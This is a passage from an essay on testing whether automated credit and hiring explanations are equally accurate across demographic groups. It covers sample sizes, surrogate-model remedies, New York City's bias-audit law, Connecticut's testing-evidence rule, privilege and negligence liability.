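Here h(x) is the model's predicted probability for the real application, and h(x̃) is the probability for an altered copy. A larger gap between the two probabilities means a worse letter.

After comparing the two groups' error rates, the auditor uses a second explanation method to generate reasons for the same refusals and tests those too. If the second method makes fewer mistakes for group B, a claimant can propose it as an alternative. If both methods show a similar gap between the groups, the lender can't solve the problem just by switching methods.

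Finally, she records the versions and all the settings of the model and the explanation software. Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity gaps can change with LIME's settings, such as how widely its altered copies vary. Without these records, an opposing expert may be unable to reproduce the result.

### How many refusals to test

By convention, researchers plan a test so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If the letters are accurate at rate p in one group and rate q in the other, the number of refusals needed from each group is about:

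n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

For 95% against 80%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0225 = 72.4, which rounds up to 73. Smaller differences need much larger samples:

| Accuracy in the two groups | Refusals needed per group |
|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 73 |
| 95% and 85% | 138 |
| 95% and 90% | 432 |
| 95% and 93% | 2,210 |

The lender refused only 1,160 people from group B, so it could not reliably detect a two-point gap even if it tested every letter. A larger sample from group A would help a little. If the lender tested all 3,200 refusals from group A, the number needed from group B to detect a five-point gap would fall from 432 to 297.

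A lender that tests 73 letters per group and finds no significant difference hasn't shown that its letters are equally accurate across groups. If the true accuracy rates were 95% and 90%, a test of that size would miss the gap about four times out of five.

### Small, overlapping and inferred groups

Samples shrink quickly when a test covers only the overlap between groups. Suppose half of group B's refused applicants are women and a tenth of those women are over 60. That leaves 58 women, which is just enough to detect a 15-point gap when they are compared with all of group A's refusals, but far too few to detect a five-point gap.

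Testing many small groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at a 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.5% for each comparison largely prevents this, but detecting a 15-point gap then requires 123 refusals per group instead of 73.

Small samples have also limited researchers. Balagopalan and colleagues left out overlapping groups because the samples for them were too small. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda had only 35 pairs of explanations involving people in more than one minority group. He found no sign that disparities compound for them, but acknowledges he could have missed a modest effect. A lender can build a larger sample by collecting refusals over several months, as long as the model stays the same.

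Inferring who belongs to a group usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the software wrongly places a fifth of group B's refused applicants in group A, and a tenth of group A's in group B. The people it labels group B then include 928 real members and 320 people from group A. The error rate is 16% for everyone labeled group B and 6% for everyone else. The measured gap therefore shrinks from 15 points to 10, and the auditor needs about 150 letters per group to detect it instead of 73.

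This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated. If the software identifies members of group B mainly by postcode, and the surrogate is least accurate for people in those postcodes, the audit could exaggerate the gap. The lender's expert will probably raise this, so the auditor should check the software's group inferences against a sample of people whose group she knows.

### Making the explanations more equal

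Refitting the surrogate is the least disruptive remedy because it doesn't change any credit decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted LIME once, then refitted it with more weight on the cases it got wrong. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps in three of four datasets without significantly affecting overall fidelity. But the improvement was statistically significant only for the income records, and only at a lenient 10% threshold, and a gap of one to two points remained in those records.

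They also trained decision trees on equal numbers from each group by repeating records from the smaller ones. This did not help in most datasets, and it substantially widened the gap for one of the intensive care models, possibly because the smallest group often wasn't the one with the worst explanations. The extra weight could therefore go to people who already had good explanations.

Changing the model itself had mixed results. The researchers retrained the law school neural network so that its predictions would reveal less about students' race. The gap in how often a decision tree matched the model fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the gap in how well the tree ranked students rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they pushed for nearly equal predicted pass rates, the model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass, which would make it useless for admissions.

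A separate surrogate for each group could work better where the model in effect applies a different cut-off to each group, since each surrogate would have only one cut-off to reproduce. But the lender would have to know an applicant's race or sex to choose her surrogate. An applicant could argue that sorting people by race to write their letters is disparate treatment under ECOA. The lender would reply that both groups get more accurate reasons and nobody is worse off. No court appears to have ruled on this. The lender would probably be safer using group membership only for testing, and then writing everyone's letters with the single method that serves the worst-off group best.

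A model simple enough to read directly needs no surrogate, so it has no fidelity gap. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Dai and colleagues discuss, argues that post-hoc explanations can be too unfaithful to be useful in high-stakes decisions. The usual objection is that complex models often predict better. A lender can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing how well they predict defaults. A simple model can still be biased, and the lender still has to decide which reasons to list, as it did for the applicant who had moved house and changed jobs.

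For explanations written by language models, the easiest remedy is a better prompt. Veldanda tested two instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, one to ignore personal characteristics and the other to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. He measured how much each explanation changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision, and compared this between groups. The prompts reduced the disparity by 78% to 95%.

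However, as Veldanda points out, the explanations might simply have become equally generic for everybody. The prompts had no significant effect on length, tone, hedging or reading difficulty. With the instruction to ignore personal characteristics, the average difference in length for Qwen3 32B rose from 74 to 101 words, though not significantly. A prompt also can't ensure that the model's reasons are true, so a lender would still have to check them against the decision.

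### What New York City's audits measure

New York City has the best-known law on testing, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits don't test explanations. Employers must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics a tool assesses, but they don't have to say why a particular person scored poorly.

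For each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. They therefore leave out age and disability.

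For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the highest scorers, who make up 12% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio for interviews is 0.5.

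Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed 116 audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so results for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants were often missing. They may also pool data from several employers. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. A few audits used invented data, including randomly generated scores.

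In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios. Suppose that 20 more people of unknown sex applied in the example above, and all were women. If the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

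The audits are also hard to use as evidence. Some employers and auditors replaced the first year's audit with the second year's at the same web address, so a candidate rejected in 2023 might not find the audit for that year. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller, who called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations,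 and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Employers can also avoid the law fairly easily. It applies only if they rely solely on a tool's output, weigh it more heavily than any other criterion, or use it to overrule human judgment. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit.

### When a test helps and when it hurts

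A test result can show that a company was careful, or that it knew about a problem and did nothing. Suppose the lender sent its 392 wrong letters evenly over a year. It would have sent 98 of them by the time of an audit at three months. The table compares three lenders, assuming that the second one fixes the problem completely.

| What the lender does | Wrong letters in the year | How it looks in court |
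|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 392 | Careless, but with no proof that it knew |
| Tests after three months and fixes the problem | 98 | Careful |
| Tests after three months and changes nothing | 392 | It sent 294 of them knowingly |

The second lender has the best chance of having its errors excused as inadvertent under Regulation B. The third is the most exposed to punitive damages.

In US federal courts, Rule 407 generally prevents claimants from using a later fix to prove earlier negligence or other culpable conduct, which makes fixing a problem less risky. Many courts still admit the test that led to the fix.

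### Connecticut's rule on testing evidence

Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 has allowed courts and the state's human rights commission to consider "anti-bias testing or other similar proactive efforts" in employment discrimination cases. They can weigh the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, its results and how the employer responded. The law requires no audit, and testing does not guarantee that an employer will win. To encourage responsible behavior, an earlier version of the bill treated testing as a defense, according to a committee report by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

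LexBlog calls testing a "mitigating factor", and a recent, thorough test followed by a quick correction would help an employer. But a bad result that the employer ignored would help the claimant.

It is less clear whether courts can count the absence of testing against an employer. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make "the lack of evidence" of testing relevant. BABL AI, a company that sells audits, says Connecticut does the same, but the Connecticut wording it quotes mentions only evidence of testing. K&L Gates' *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) quotes the words "or lack of evidence", but that passage uses a different name for the technology, so it may come from an earlier draft. An employee could still point out in court that her employer never tested its software.

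Tests of explanations could count as "similar proactive efforts" if they help an employer find a proxy. A developer's test may carry little weight if it used other employers' applicants. Employers may also have trouble getting useful results, because the law requires developers to share information but doesn't list what information they must create (King and Ray, 2026, *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*).

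### Keeping the results confidential

Companies can sometimes withhold test results from claimants by having lawyers direct the work, as Workday did with its bias-testing data. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits.

Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a claimant who obtains the letters and access to the model can have her own expert run the same test. A company generally can't rely on a favorable test in court while withholding the rest of the same analysis. If an employer in Connecticut keeps its tests privileged, the court can't give it credit for them.

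ECOA also gives lenders a privilege for the results of some "self-tests" if they correct any likely violations they find. Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that create information the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. Sending invented applications through the system would probably qualify, but comparing old letters with the files would not. Altering real applications and running them again is harder to classify, because the applications come from the files but the new scores don't. A lender loses this privilege if it uses the results to defend itself.

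### Whether liability discourages testing

Companies have some reason not to look for problems. Colorado, for example, requires them to disclose the limitations they know about. If courts also punished every company that tested and found a gap between groups, fewer would test.

But ignorance protects a company less than this argument implies. A lender must give accurate reasons whether or not it has checked them, and it can be liable for disparate impact even if it didn't know about the disparity. In the table above, the lender that tested and fixed the problem sent 294 fewer wrong letters than the one that never tested. Testing worsens a lender's legal position mainly if the lender ignores the result.

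The opposing claim, that failing to test is itself negligent, is most convincing when a bad explanation can injure someone. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose doctors use the skin cancer tool on 50 melanomas a year in patients with dark skin. If the tool highlights the wrong spot in 18% of these cases instead of 4%, it produces seven more misleading heat maps a year. If one in ten of those leads to a late diagnosis, and each late diagnosis does $500,000 of harm, the expected harm is $350,000 a year. Sorting existing test results by skin color would cost far less, though it would prevent harm only if the developer could act on the result.

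A developer could argue that its competitors don't test their explanations by group either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboat owners made a similar argument about not carrying radios and lost, because a whole industry can be careless. But no court appears to have held that failing to test explanations by group is negligent in itself. The economic loss rule would also usually block a negligence claim over a refused loan.

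The worry about discouraging tests is most justified when a company finds a gap it can't easily close. Refitting LIME narrowed some gaps but didn't eliminate them, and a lender that knows this can no longer call the remaining errors inadvertent. It can calculate its reasons directly from the model or switch to a simpler model, but either may cost more than not testing. Courts could reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a prompt, documented attempt to correct errors as evidence of care, even if some remain, and by giving no credit to a company that chose not to test.
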